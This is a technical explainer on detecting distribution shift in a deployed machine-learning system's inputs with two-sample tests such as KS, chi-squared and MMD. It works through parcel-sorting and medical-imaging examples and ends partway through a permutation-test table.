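# Detecting distribution shift in a deployed system's input stream with two-sample tests

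## What it means for a whole stream of inputs to shift

Distribution shift detection is the statistical monitoring of a deployed machine-learning system for changes in the data it receives. Developers train and test a system on data from a particular period, place or population, and the error rate they measure holds for inputs of that kind. The inputs may change after deployment, for example when a hospital buys a new camera, a warehouse takes on a new supplier or an epidemic arrives. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that software built on machine learning tends to fail silently in such cases. It keeps producing answers, and nothing in them shows that the old error rate no longer applies.

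This monitoring compares two samples of inputs. The reference sample comes from conditions in which the operator knows that the system works. The window, or batch, consists of recent inputs, say the last hundred. Each sample is drawn from a distribution, meaning the probabilities of different inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the reference sample and the one now producing inputs. The operator can observe only the samples, and even two samples from the same distribution differ a little. A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether the difference between the samples is too large to be due to chance.

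### Strange inputs and changed mixes

Much monitoring research concerns single inputs and is usually called out-of-distribution detection. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the general method, which is to compute a score from one input and flag that input if the score falls below a threshold. A batch-level test instead applies to a whole window of inputs. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when the window shrinks to one input, the problem becomes ordinary anomaly detection.

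The two methods can disagree about the same data. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which every new image could also have come from the old distribution, but the frequencies have changed. For instance, a screening system validated across many hospitals might end up mostly in hospitals with poor cameras. An outlier detector would not flag the new images, because the validation data already contained plenty of poor ones. Such a shift can still have serious consequences. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal photographs. The network caught between 50% and 79% of patients needing referral, depending on their ethnic group,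 so its overall accuracy depends on who comes to the clinic.

Pooling also helps when each input is only slightly odd. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six methods that score one photograph at a time rated a random photograph from the new collection as more suspicious than a random one from the old collection only 71% to 77% of the time. The best of the window tests had high detection rates with just 16 photographs, because the weak evidence from each one adds up.

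Conversely, a batch-level test will usually miss one bizarre input among a hundred ordinary ones, because a single input hardly changes the mix. Even when the test raises an alarm, most versions don't show whether any particular input is abnormal. An operator who wants to catch both strange inputs and shifts in the mix needs a per-input monitor as well as a batch-level test.

### A window of parcels

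A warehouse robot uses its camera to read a printed mark on fragile parcels, which it grips more gently than the others. In a long run of reference records, 10% of parcels carry the mark. In the latest window of 100 parcels, 20 do. The robot has handled thousands of fragile parcels, and none of these 20 looks unusual. The higher count could mean that the mix of parcels has changed, or it could be due to chance.

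The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has shifted. Here it means that each parcel still has a 10% chance of being fragile, independently of the others. The number of fragile parcels N in a window then follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and

P(N ≥ 20) = Σ (from k = 20 to 100) C(100, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(100−k) ≈ 0.002.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. About one window in 500 would contain 20 or more fragile parcels by chance.

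To turn p-values into alarms, the operator chooses a significance level, α, before looking at the window. This is the highest chance the operator will accept of one test raising a false alarm (a "type I error"), which is an alarm when nothing has shifted. If α is 5%, the operator sets the alarm to go off at 16 or more fragile parcels. This gives a false alarm in about 4.0% of unshifted windows, whereas a threshold of 15 would give one in 7.3%. The window with 20 fragile parcels therefore raises an alarm.

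Power is the chance of an alarm when a given shift is present. If the true share of fragile parcels has doubled to 20%, a window has an 87% chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 16 fragile parcels. Power is lower for smaller shifts, at 43% if the share has risen to 15% and 14% if it has risen to 12%. A stricter significance level also lowers power. With α = 0.5%, the threshold rises to 19 parcels, and the power against a doubled share drops from 87% to 64%.

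Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, explain why designers usually control false alarms first. However many observations there are, some shifts are too small to detect, so no detector can guarantee catching every shift, but it is possible to limit false alarms. For the same reason, a window without an alarm is weak evidence that the inputs have not shifted. In their MIT course notes, *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I*, Orloff and Bloom (2022) prefer to say "do not reject" the null hypothesis rather than "accept" it.

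People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The American Statistical Association warns against this in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The parcel example shows how wrong this reading can be. Suppose the fragile share doubles in only one window out of every thousand. For every thousand windows, the threshold of 16 then produces about 40 false alarms and usually one true alarm. Only about 2% of the alarms are genuine, even though the test has a significance level under 5% and a power of 87%.

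A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis only if the other assumptions behind it also hold. The calculation above treats parcels as independent. If they arrive on pallets of ten, and each pallet is either all fragile or all sturdy, 20 fragile parcels are two fragile pallets out of ten. At least that many would arrive by chance 26% of the time, rather than 0.2%.

The calculation also treats the 10% figure as exact, which is reasonable only when the reference sample is large. If that sample held just 100 parcels, 10 of them fragile, the reference share would be uncertain too. One can then pool all 200 parcels, 30 of them fragile, and split them at random into two groups of 100. The group representing the window gets 20 or more fragile parcels about 4% of the time, so the same window is much weaker evidence of a shift. This second calculation is a true two-sample test because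 it allows for chance in both samples.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as the camera image of a parcel, and y for the right answer, here "fragile" or "sturdy". The joint distribution of the two splits in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) defines the standard kinds of shift according to which factor changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input does not. For example, more of the parcels might come in grey wrapping, while a marked grey parcel is exactly as fragile as before.

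In label shift, the mix of classes p(y) changes while the inputs within each class look the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it labels 5% of patients positive, because an outbreak has made pneumonia more common without changing how it appears on an X-ray.

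Label shift can also change the right answer for an individual input. Suppose the printed marks are gone and the robot must judge by the carton. Half of the fragile goods come in thin cartons, and so do a tenth of the sturdy ones. When 10% of goods are fragile, a thin carton holds something fragile with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or 36%. When the fragile share doubles, the probability rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or 56%. Thin cartons, however, only go from 14% to 18% of the stream the camera records, a much smaller change than the doubling of the fragile share.

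In concept shift, p(y | x) changes: the same input now calls for a different answer. A supplier that used to ship towels in plain cartons might start to ship glassware in them. (Usage varies. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, and other writers call a change in p(y | x) "real drift" and a change in p(x) "virtual drift".)

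These distinctions matter because deployed systems rarely receive the right answers in time. In fraud detection, it may take 30 to 180 days to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent (Solozobov, 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*). Until then, a test can use only the inputs and whatever the operator can compute from them, including the system's outputs.

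Covariate shift is by definition a change in the inputs, so a test on unlabelled inputs can detect it, given enough data and a summary of each input that preserves the change. Label shift is usually detectable too. Lipton and colleagues proved that, under label shift, the mix of true classes has changed if and only if the mix of a classifier's predicted classes has changed. This holds even for an inaccurate classifier, provided that every class present in deployment also occurred in training and that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. Invertibility means that the classifier's pattern of right and wrong answers differs enough between classes for the true class proportions to be calculated from its predictions.

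A test on inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the link between inputs and outcomes changes but p(x) does not. The window has the same distribution as it would have had without the shift, and so does every quantity computed from it. The chance of an alarm therefore stays at the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million consumer loans by altering the link between borrowers' features and outcomes while leaving the features alone. Four label-free monitors, two of them based on the model's confidence, registered a change of exactly zero in every window. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that a test on feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to an output, also cannot reveal concept shift when the inputs keep their distribution.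 In simulations in Oda's *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that used only inputs detected covariate shift after 1,000 observations but missed every pure concept change.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often concept shift occurs without a change in the inputs. Lu and colleagues write that p(x) and p(y | x) change together in many real applications, and Cobb and Van Looveren consider it reasonable to assume that a shift leaves some trace in the inputs unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The glassware supplier, for example, may well use heavier tape or ship on different days. But an operator can't be sure that such side effects will appear or that the test will be sensitive to them.

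### The parts of a detector

Lu and colleagues describe shift detectors as a sequence of four stages, and later surveys have kept the scheme with small changes. In this report, a detector consists of a reference sample to compare with the window, a representation, a test statistic and a threshold. For the parcels, the reference sample is the long run of past records, the representation is 1 for a fragile parcel and 0 for a sturdy one, the test statistic is the number of fragile parcels in the window, and the threshold is 16.

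The operator can keep the reference sample fixed, let it grow, or slide it along behind the window. A fixed reference lets a slow change build up until it becomes detectable, whereas a sliding one may absorb the change. The reference also has to match the conditions in which the window was recorded. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of an image classifier whose reference sample mixes day and night photographs. Any window recorded at night differs from that mixture, so a plain test of equality would raise an alarm every night, even though the change is expected. They add that if the detector uses the model itself, the reference sample should exclude the model's training data.

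The detector reduces each input to a short list of numbers, called the representation, and will miss a shift that leaves those numbers unchanged. The test statistic condenses the difference between the two samples into one number. To interpret that number, the operator needs to know how large it tends to be when nothing has shifted, and the threshold encodes this. Some published detectors leave the user to pick the threshold by hand. Cobb and Van Looveren regard such detectors as unusable in practice because the user cannot know how often they will raise false alarms.

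### What to do with an alarm

An alarm shows at most that the inputs have changed. It does not show why, or whether the change is harmful. The fault may lie in a scanner rather than the model, for example. The most cautious response is therefore to investigate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that after an alarm a hospital work with the model's developers, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to find the root cause and then decide whether to correct anything.

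A detected shift can also prompt retraining on recent data, sometimes automatically. The Drift Detection Method, an early detector, tracks a model's error rate and so needs labels. It starts training a replacement when the error rate reaches a warning level and switches to the replacement at a higher level. How much retraining helps depends on the kind of shift. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a concept change raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one stream. After a pure covariate shift, it used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

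The operator can also pause the system or restrict what it may do. Solozobov's scheme for lending and fraud systems escalates from more manual review to a more conservative decision policy, and then to full rollback. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. When it was tested on a robot steering by camera, the alert came before the failure. Timing matters far more for this use than for the others, because a pause has to come before the harm, while an investigation or a retraining run can still be worthwhile a day late. Almansour and Tonguz note that a fast-flying drone may have only milliseconds to get from image to response.

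## Reducing each input to a few numbers

For the parcels, one yes-or-no entry per input was enough. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers and a text has no fixed length, so finding a good representation for them takes more work. The operator chooses the representation in advance and computes it the same way for the reference sample and the window. This choice can change the result of a two-sample test, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes. Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014), in *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a hairline difference between X-ray images, which may matter a great deal but which a monitor of colour distributions will miss.

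### The difficulty with raw inputs

Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of 784 numbers, and each small colour photograph in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, consists of 3,072. Many two-sample tests use distances between pairs of inputs, and in so many dimensions irrelevant variation can hide a real difference between the two distributions.

Suppose each input consists of d independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a shift raises the mean of one of them to 1. The squared distance averages 2d between two unshifted inputs and 2d + 1 between an unshifted and a shifted input. When d = 1, those averages are 2 and 3, and squared distances between unshifted inputs have a standard deviation of 2.8. When d = 784, the averages are 1,568 and 1,569, and the standard deviation is 79.

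Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) simulated this kind of shift in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test based on the similarity of pairs of inputs, and its power fell as they added dimensions, whatever setting they chose for the similarity measure. They point out that one of the earlier experiments suggesting that dimension hardly matters had moved the mean of every coordinate, so each added dimension brought more evidence of the shift. They argue that a fair comparison should hold constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that governs how hard they are to tell apart.

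A reduction therefore makes a shift easier to detect if it discards numbers unrelated to the shift, and harder if it discards numbers that the shift changes. The operator usually has to choose a reduction without knowing what the shift will be.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces a list of D numbers to a shorter list of K. It finds the direction along which the training data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Each output is the input's position along one of these directions. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which accounted for roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

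The trouble is that variance describes how much inputs differ from one another in normal times, and a shift need not follow the same directions. Take the weight and volume of the warehouse's parcels, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, since big parcels tend to be heavy. The components are then

(weight + volume) / √2, with variance 1.8, and
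(weight − volume) / √2, with variance 0.2.

The first principal component holds 90% of the total variance, so an operator might well keep only that one. If a new supplier then sends small, dense goods that raise the average weight by 0.5 and lower the average volume by 0.5, the first component does not change. The second moves by 0.71, or 1.6 of its own standard deviations, but the operator has discarded it.

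Kuncheva and Faithfull recommend keeping the components with the *lowest* variance, contrary to normal practice. If a component has standard deviation σ and its mean moves by Δ, the Bhattacharyya distance between its old and new distributions is Δ² / (8σ²) for normal data, so the same move produces a larger distance when σ is small. Their argument concerns changes unrelated to the structure of the data, such as a failed sensor that outputs noise.

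Tveten (2019) worked out when this advice holds for two correlated variables in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* The low-variance component is more sensitive if only one mean changes or only one variance rises, whereas the high-variance component is more sensitive if positively correlated variables both rise by the same amount, and usually if one variance falls. In Tveten's simulations with 20 and 100 variables, low-variance components were more sensitive on average, but the results varied widely with the original correlations and the type of change. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) builds on this result with a method that simulates the changes the operator expects and ranks components by their sensitivity to them, so it helps only as far as the operator can predict the kind of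 shift.

### Random projections and autoencoders

A sparse random projection also turns D numbers into K weighted sums, but it picks the weights by chance. Each weight is

+√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v),
0 with probability 1 − 1/v,
−√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v),

where v = √D. (Rabanser and colleagues print v = 1/√D, which would make some of the probabilities greater than 1.) For an MNIST image, v is 28, so each output adds or subtracts about 28 of the 784 pixels and ignores the rest. The operator draws the weights once and then keeps them. The method is cheap and needs no training data.

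Projections that mix pixels can dilute a shift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiments. When noise was added to every image, tests on the individual pixels typically detected it from 50 images, whereas tests on 32 random projections needed 10,000.

Mixing columns can also expose a shift that isn't visible in any single column. If two columns become more positively correlated, their sum varies more, even if each column's own distribution stays the same. Pullu and colleagues tested five families of synthetic streams in which the relation between the features and the label changed, and they included the label among the columns. Tests on random projections detected the change in all five families, while column-by-column tests missed it in two.

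An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder φ compresses an input x into K numbers, and the decoder ψ reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² small. For shift detection, the operator uses only the encoder's K numbers. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can capture curved patterns in the data, but its training objective has a similar weakness because it adds up errors over the whole image. If the mark on a fragile parcel covers a few pixels, the encoder can drop it with almost no increase in the total error.

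Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained encoder, whose weights kept their random starting values. This amounts to a random projection with non-linear steps and layers that respond to local patterns in the image. It matched or slightly beat the trained encoder when they used MMD, but the trained encoder did better in small windows when they tested each number separately. So training an encoder to reconstruct images does not clearly improve shift detection.

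### The deployed classifier's own outputs

A deployed classifier already reduces each input to a predicted class. Lipton and colleagues proposed testing those predictions for a shift. They named the method black box shift detection because it requires no access to the classifier's inner workings.

Their guarantee that predictions reveal label shift follows from a short argument. Let p stand for probabilities in the reference distribution and q for probabilities in the current one. Let y be an input's true class and ŷ its predicted class. The law of total probability gives

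q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ q(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j).

The classifier is fixed, and its prediction depends only on the input. Under label shift, inputs of class j have the same distribution as before, so the classifier assigns them to class i as often as before:

q(ŷ = i | y = j) = p(ŷ = i | y = j).

These probabilities form the confusion matrix C, whose column j records how the classifier labels inputs that truly belong to class j. Write the class frequencies as vectors p_y and q_y and the prediction frequencies as p_ŷ and q_ŷ. Then p_ŷ = C p_y and q_ŷ = C q_y, and subtracting one from the other gives

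q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (q_y − p_y).

If the class mix has not changed, the right side is zero, so the predictions have not shifted either. Conversely, if the predictions have not shifted, C times the change in the class mix is zero. An invertible matrix sends only the zero vector to zero, so the class mix cannot have changed. The operator can estimate C from labelled reference data and then calculate the new class mix as C⁻¹ q_ŷ.

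Suppose the warehouse robot labels 80% of fragile parcels "fragile" and wrongly gives 5% of sturdy ones the same label. The confusion matrix, with fragile first, is

C = [0.80 0.05; 0.20 0.95].

When 10% of parcels are fragile, the robot labels 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5% of them fragile. If the true share doubles to 20%, the robot labels 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 20% of them fragile. To recover the true share from the robot's 20%, the operator subtracts the false-label rate and divides by the difference between the two rates, which gives (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 20%. Any change in the true share changes the predicted share by 0.75 times as much.

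A worse classifier shrinks the change further. If the robot labelled 30% of fragile parcels and 20% of sturdy ones fragile, the same doubling would raise the predicted share only from 21% to 22%. The matrix would still be invertible, but a test would need far more parcels to detect the change. If the robot labelled 20% of both kinds fragile, the matrix would not be invertible, and the predicted share would stay at 20% whatever the true share was.

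Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing between classifiers by the smallest singular value of the estimated confusion matrix C, which measures how much C shrinks a change in the worst case. In their experiment, they removed some of the fives from a set of MNIST digits. A classifier trained for five passes through the data gave the test more power than one trained for a single pass, and its smallest singular value was also higher. When they removed half of the fives, the test on predictions had more power than a kernel test on the pixels.

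The guarantee fails if the inputs within a class also change. Suppose the fragile share doubles to 20% just as a dirty lens reduces the share of fragile parcels that the robot labels correctly from 80% to 42.5%. The robot then labels 0.425 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 12.5% of parcels fragile, exactly as before, so its predicted labels show no shift. Yet it now mishandles 115 fragile parcels in every thousand parcels, up from 20.

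### Soft and hard outputs

So far the robot has output only a label, which is called a hard output. Most classifiers also compute a probability for each class, and the list of these probabilities is called a soft output. The probabilities determine the label but not vice versa, so any shift that changes the distribution of labels also changes the distribution of soft outputs. The dirty lens might well change the soft outputs, because many fragile parcels would receive middling probabilities.

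Soft outputs can also help when a classifier's confusion matrix is not invertible. Lipton and colleagues consider a rare class that never gets the highest probability, so the classifier never predicts it. Suppose the robot gives fragile parcels an average probability of 0.4 of being fragile and sturdy parcels 0.1, and never goes above 0.5 for any parcel, so it labels them all sturdy. When the fragile share doubles from 10% to 20%, the average probability of being fragile across all parcels still rises from 0.13 to 0.16.

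Rabanser and colleagues found that soft outputs worked better than hard ones at every window size. With 100 images, for example, tests on soft outputs detected 47% of the simulated shifts, compared with 22% for hard outputs. They used a different test for each kind of output, which may explain part of the gap. Soft outputs also have drawbacks. A classifier with a thousand classes produces a thousand numbers, which brings back some of the difficulty of raw inputs. The probabilities can also drift without changing any decision, so an alarm may be about a shift that has not yet affected what the system does.

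### Embeddings from pretrained models

An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input in one of its last layers before the output. The operator can take it from the deployed model or from a large model that someone else trained on broad data. Language models provide embeddings of text in the same way.

A classifier's training rewards it for keeping whatever helps with its own task. Other properties of the input may fade from its outputs and even from its embeddings. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, measured how much this matters for chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They compared the classifier's soft outputs with embeddings from several encoders:

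- a network with random weights
- the deployed classifier
- a network trained to classify everyday photographs
- self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, trained either on everyday photographs or on medical images

They shrank each embedding to 32 numbers with PCA before testing it.

The test on outputs was best at detecting changes in how common a disease was, as the argument about label shift would suggest. The test on embeddings caught less than half of these changes on average, but it was better at detecting changes in the patients or the equipment. When the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients changed, the test on outputs raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. The test on self-supervised embeddings detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The deployed classifier's embeddings did worse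 than the self-supervised ones, so the classifier had already lost some of the information before its final layer. Roschewitz and colleagues used different tests for outputs and embeddings, which may explain part of the difference between those two, but they used the same test for all the encoders.

An operator doesn't need to train a special encoder to get this benefit. In the same experiments, the self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs sometimes detected a change of scanner better than the one trained on medical images. The choice of network still matters, however. Almansour and Tonguz embedded aerial photographs with three classifiers and found that the same test could behave differently depending on the network.

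General embeddings may also reflect changes that don't affect the deployed model. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that looks for tumours in tissue images. They compared images from three reference hospitals with images from two others that used different scanners. In the model's 512-number embeddings, images from each new hospital differed from the reference images by about 25 times the normal variation on two standard distance measures. Yet the model's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. The model's predicted probabilities were a better hint of this difference, as they bunched around 0.5 at the first hospital and separated tumours from normal tissue more clearly at the second.

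Since tests on outputs and tests on general embeddings miss different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues ran both and combined the results. With 1,000 images, the combination had a detection rate above 80% for nearly every kind of shift they tried. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, likewise reports that a monitor based on predicted probabilities for 14 diseases became more sensitive when autoencoder features were added. When several tests are run together, each must meet a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate within its limit.

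### Shifts hidden by the representation

Every reduction in this section can map different inputs to the same point. When PCA or a random projection reduces 784 pixels to 32 numbers, an image can change in at least 752 independent directions without changing its representation.

Reducing each input to a few numbers can hide a shift completely. For example, two suppliers use identical brown cartons. The first ships glassware and puts a white label on the left side of the carton, and the second ships towels and puts the same label on the right. Each image is reduced to its average brightness, which does not depend on where the label is. The glassware supplier accounts for 10% of cartons in the reference sample and 60% in the window. A person looking at the images would notice this change at once, but the brightness values have the same distribution in both samples, so photographing more cartons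 will not help the test detect it.

The reduction also makes this covariate shift look like a concept shift. It is a covariate shift because the right answer for any given image is the same as before. But among cartons of a given brightness, the share holding something fragile has risen from 10% to 60%, so to anyone working only with the representation it is a concept shift. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) warns of this effect in embeddings. The effect cannot occur if the right answer depends on the input only through the representation, but here the answer depends on more than brightness.

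Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they may be "exceedingly unlikely" when nobody is trying to fool the detector. That is plausible for a shift that vanishes exactly, but a shift can be practically invisible without doing so. For example, the change in the proportion of women among X-ray patients was an ordinary shift, and the classifier's outputs did not reveal it.

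They also say that their approach is no defence against "worst-case adversarial attacks". Their experiments included images with small alterations designed to make a classifier err, and tests on soft outputs detected these 83% of the time with 1,000 images. When Pullu and colleagues repeated the experiments, tests on the individual pixels of CIFAR-10 images and on random projections never detected such alterations with 1,000 images, and MMD on the pixels did so 7% of the time. The soft outputs probably did well because the alterations were designed to change the classifier's answer, and so changed the numbers being tested. An attacker who knew the representation could instead look for harmful inputs that leave its distribution unchanged. Adding a second representation would make the search harder, but the two together would still contain far fewer numbers than the input, so some changes would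 affect neither.

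## Comparing the two samples

Once every input is a short list of numbers, the detector can compare the reference sample with the window. The common two-sample tests differ in the statistic they use and in how they find its threshold.

### The KS test and the Bonferroni correction

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one number per input. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference inputs with a value of at most z, and F_win(z) the same share for the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

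D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_win(z)|.

Suppose that 50 of 100 reference parcels weigh 2 kg or less, but only 30 of 100 parcels in the window do. If the gap is no larger at any other weight, D is 0.20.

D depends only on how the values from the two samples interleave when sorted, so converting kilograms to grams, or taking logarithms, leaves it the same. For continuous data, its distribution under the null hypothesis is therefore the same whatever the distribution of weights, and Hinder and colleagues note that the p-value can come straight from a formula. With n reference inputs and m window inputs, both reasonably large, the test raises an alarm when

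D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm)).

For two samples of 100 and α = 5%, the threshold is 0.19. The gap of 0.20 is just over it, with a p-value of about 0.04.

A representation with 32 numbers needs 32 such tests. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction tests each of K numbers at level α/K instead. The chance of any false alarm is then at most K · α/K = α, whether or not the tests are independent. With K = 32, a p-value has to be below 0.16% to raise an alarm. That requires a gap of 0.27, so the change in parcel weights no longer raises one.

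The correction is stricter than necessary when the numbers are correlated. If all 32 were copies of the same number, the actual false-alarm rate would be 0.16% rather than 5%. Rabanser and colleagues used it anyway, because milder corrections typically require assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. To their surprise, corrected KS tests detected shifts about as well as tests that compare all the numbers jointly.

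*AEGIS*, a framework for monitoring medical AI, runs a KS test with the correction on each feature, then scores the window by the share of features that have shifted. It flags minor drift only when that share reaches 30%, rather than raising an alarm at the first significant result. This makes false alarms even rarer, but a large change in two features out of ten would go unflagged.

### The chi-squared test on predicted classes

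A classifier's predicted labels have no natural order, so a KS test does not suit them. The chi-squared test compares counts. Write O for the number of inputs from one sample that received a given label, and E for the number to expect if both samples had the same mix of labels. The statistic adds up over both samples and all C classes:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose the warehouse robot labels 25 of 200 reference parcels fragile, and 40 of 200 parcels in the window. That is 65 out of 400 overall, so without a shift one would expect 32.5 fragile labels and 167.5 sturdy ones in each sample. All four counts are off by 7.5, and

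X² = 2 · 7.5²/32.5 + 2 · 7.5²/167.5 ≈ 4.13.

When nothing has shifted, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. For two classes the 5% threshold is 3.84, so the test on the robot's labels raises an alarm, with a p-value of 0.042. For ten classes the threshold is 16.9, so a change confined to one class must be larger for the test to detect it. The approximation becomes unreliable when some expected counts are very small, so an operator with many rare classes may have to merge some.

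### A shift in correlation alone

In the parcel example, weight and volume are each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The warehouse then takes on suppliers of small, dense goods and of large, light ones, and the correlation drops to 0. The distributions of weight and volume each stay the same.

Separate KS tests on weight and volume will raise alarms only at their false-alarm rate, no matter how many parcels pass. But the shift could matter a great deal. If the robot predicts a parcel's weight as 0.8 times its volume, which was the best guess under the old correlation, the standard deviation of its error rises from 0.60 to 1.28.

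The operator could add a column for weight minus volume. Its standard deviation rises from 0.63 to 1.41, which a KS test can detect. But 32 features form 496 pairs, and each extra column makes the Bonferroni correction stricter. Random projections avoid the need to choose pairs, though Hinder and colleagues warn that they may not work well in practice. Pullu and colleagues report that in controlled experiments by Hinder's group, feature-by-feature KS tests did little better than chance when only the correlation changed, while kernel tests did better.

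### Maximum mean discrepancy

The best-known kernel test compares whole lists of numbers at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from the idea that two distributions are the same if every well-behaved function has the same average under both. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference in averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. They build the class from a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two inputs are, and the search for the best function then reduces to a formula:

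MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, y and y′ are independent draws from the current one, and E denotes an average. The formula adds the average similarities within the two distributions and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If nothing has shifted, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero.

The choice of kernel determines which shifts the test can detect. For single numbers with k(x, y) = xy, MMD² is just the squared difference between the two means, so the test misses a change in spread. A polynomial kernel of degree two also takes account of the variance, but misses a change in the tails that leaves the mean and variance alone. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

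k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It is "characteristic", meaning that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the correlation example, with γ = 1.6, the average similarity is 0.442 between parcels from the old distribution, 0.385 between parcels from the new one, and 0.397 between an old parcel and a new one. MMD² is therefore 0.442 + 0.385 − 2 × 0.397 = 0.033. This is small but not zero, so the test will detect the shift given enough parcels.

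The bandwidth γ sets the scale at which two inputs count as similar. If γ is tiny, no two inputs count as similar, and if it is huge, all of them do. In both cases the three averages nearly coincide and MMD² is close to zero. The median rule sets γ to the median distance between all pairs of inputs in the pooled samples, which is about 1.6 in the parcel example. Reddi and colleagues call the rule a heuristic because no theory explains when it is a good choice. It is nonetheless common. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) also describes its use in locating change points, a problem the paper treats as a close relative of two-sample testing in which the time of the change is unknown.

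The detector estimates MMD² by replacing each expectation with an average over pairs of inputs, excluding pairs of an input with itself. The estimate is right on average but can be slightly negative.

### Turning MMD into a p-value by permutation

Unlike D in the KS test, MMD² has a null distribution that depends on the data, so there is no universal table of thresholds. A permutation test gets around this. If nothing has shifted and the inputs are independent, the pooled inputs are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they are arranged. It is then arbitrary which of them carry the label "reference" and which "window". The test runs as follows:

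1. Compute MMD² for the real reference sample and window.
2. Pool the inputs, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes and compute MMD² again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of arrangements, including the real one, whose MMD² is at least as large as the real value.

Suppose three reference parcels weigh 1, 2 and 3 kg and three parcels in the window weigh 6, 7 and 8 kg. The 15 pairwise distances have a median of 4, so γ = 4. Parcels 1 kg apart have a similarity of exp(−1/16) = 0.94, and parcels 5 kg apart have a similarity of 0.21. The average similarity is 0.886 within each sample and 0.244 between the samples, so MMD² = 0.886 + 0.886 − 2 × 0.244 = 1.28.

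There are only ten ways to divide six parcels into two groups of three, if it does not matter which group comes first:

| One group | Other group | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 1.28 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 3, 7, 8 | 0.02 |
| 1, 2, 8 | 3, 6, 7 | −0.02 |
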